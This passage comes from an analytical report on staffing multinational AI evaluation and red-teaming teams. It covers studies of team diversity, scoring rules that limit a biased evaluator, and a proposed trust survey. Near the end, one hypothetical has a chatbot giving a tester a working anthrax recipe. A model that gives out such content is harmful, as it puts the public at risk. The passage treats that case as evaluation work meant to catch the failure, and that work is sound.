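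Culture is also a problem for teams drawn only from allies. If agencies are generous to countries that resemble their own, a British or Canadian evaluator might share an American colleague's blind spots about an American developer. A Japanese or Kenyan evaluator might notice more but would have more difficulty getting access to the most sensitive material.

### Whether diverse teams work better

Unlike judges and rating agencies, which mostly score alone, evaluators have to work together. The standard reference on how cultural diversity affects teams is *Unraveling the Effects of Cultural Diversity in Teams* (2010), a meta-analysis by Stahl, Maznevski and colleagues of 108 studies covering 10,632 teams. Such a meta-analysis converts each study's result to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Culturally diverse teams were more creative and more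 satisfied, but had more conflict about the task and felt less united. The effects were similar whether the cultural differences were between countries or within one.

The average correlations with cultural diversity were all below 0.2, so it accounted for less than 4% of the variation between teams on any of these measures. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out in overall performance.

Newer reviews have not changed that picture much. *Team Creativity/Innovation in Culturally Diverse Teams* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) found that teams were more innovative if their members differed in values and ways of thinking, but not if they differed only in visible traits. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 615 reports and found that the average correlation with performance was positive for every kind of diversity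 examined, but below 0.1, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in performance. The correlation was somewhat stronger for complex and creative tasks.

Red-teaming is such a task, so a varied team might find a few more ways around a model's safeguards. Variety in training and experience would probably help more than variety in nationality, since people from different countries who all took the same computer science course may think alike.

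Most of these studies concern teams of company employees or students, who can usually talk freely to each other. Export rules could stop two members of an AI team from discussing the same answer, so the losses from poor communication would probably be larger than the average in these studies. Conflict about the task may do less harm in evaluation than in a sales department, because a colleague who keeps insisting that the team stopped testing too early can expose a false report of "safe".

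### Five evaluators and one biased score

A panel's scoring rule can limit how much one biased member changes the result. Suppose five evaluators score the quality of a developer's safeguards out of 100, and their honest scores are 60, 64, 67, 70 and 74. The developer needs 70 to pass. One evaluator comes from the developer's country and adds a fixed amount to their honest score. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the other three. Ski jumping also drops the highest and lowest of its five judges' scores.

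| What the home evaluator does | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores honestly | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Raises 74 to 84 | 69 | 67 | 67 |
| Raises 67 to 77 | 69 | 70 | 69.3 |
| Raises 60 to 70 | 69 | 70 | 69 |
| Raises 67 to 92 | 72 | 70 | 69.3 |
| Raises 60 to 85, while an ally raises 67 to 92 | 77 | 74 | 76.3 |

The median is sometimes less safe than the other rules. If the home evaluator's honest score is in the middle, adding 10 points lifts the median to the pass mark but leaves the mean and trimmed mean below it. The median and trimmed mean protect better against large favours than the mean does, because adding 25 points instead of 10 raises neither any further. Neither protects much against two people who cooperate, as the last row shows.

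Dropping scores also discards information. If honest scores follow a normal distribution, the median of five scores varies about 20% more from panel to panel than their mean. Zitzewitz concluded that both winter sports dropped too many scores, and that this may have encouraged vote trading in figure skating, where a judge needed allies to influence the result.

The other four evaluators could imitate the ski jumping judges and each take off 2.5 points to cancel a favour of 10. But if their colleague had been honest, the average would fall from 67 to 65, and the developer could fairly complain. A simpler rule is to leave out an evaluator's score for developers from their own country. In the example, the average of the remaining four lies between 65.3 and 68.8, however large the favour was. The evaluator could still attend the test and write a dissent, which keeps most of a compatriot's value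 as a witness without letting them change the average.

All these rules suit judgements of quality but not searches for a hidden danger. If one of five testers gets a working anthrax recipe from a chatbot and the other four fail, the median result is that the safeguards held. The team should try to reproduce the one success instead of discarding it as an outlier.

### What training can and cannot correct

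Both the exercises and the statistical studies suggest that people of different nationalities can do demanding work together with little difficulty or loss of performance. The Ricketts sailed without obvious trouble, and the average effect of diversity on performance is close to zero. The evidence also suggests that position affects behaviour. The NuDiVe hosts defended the side they had been given, rating agencies favoured their home countries, and judges behaved differently depending on who had chosen them.

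The exercises and the statistical studies suggest different remedies. The evaluators of NuDiVe wanted better drills and stricter procedures, which would have kept the container in the right room. But Olympic judges are experienced professionals with detailed rules, and they still favour compatriots. Drills seem likely to correct mistakes but not favouritism, which depends on who appoints, pays and promotes the evaluator. A mixed AI team would need both better drills and changes to how its members are appointed, paid and promoted, and an exercise between willing partners tests only the drills. Organisers could test for favouritism by secretly paying some players a bonus for a clean report and seeing whether their colleagues notice.

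Both kinds of evidence mostly show what evaluators do, not whether outsiders believe them. A survey experiment could measure belief more directly. Researchers would give everyone the same report on an AI model, tell some people that the evaluators were all American and others that the team included someone from their own country, and ask whether they trusted the finding. To detect a five-percentage-point difference reliably, they would need about 1,600 people in each group. Far fewer officials decide on AI policy. With 100 of them in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more, so it might miss a smaller gain in trust among the people whose trust matters most.
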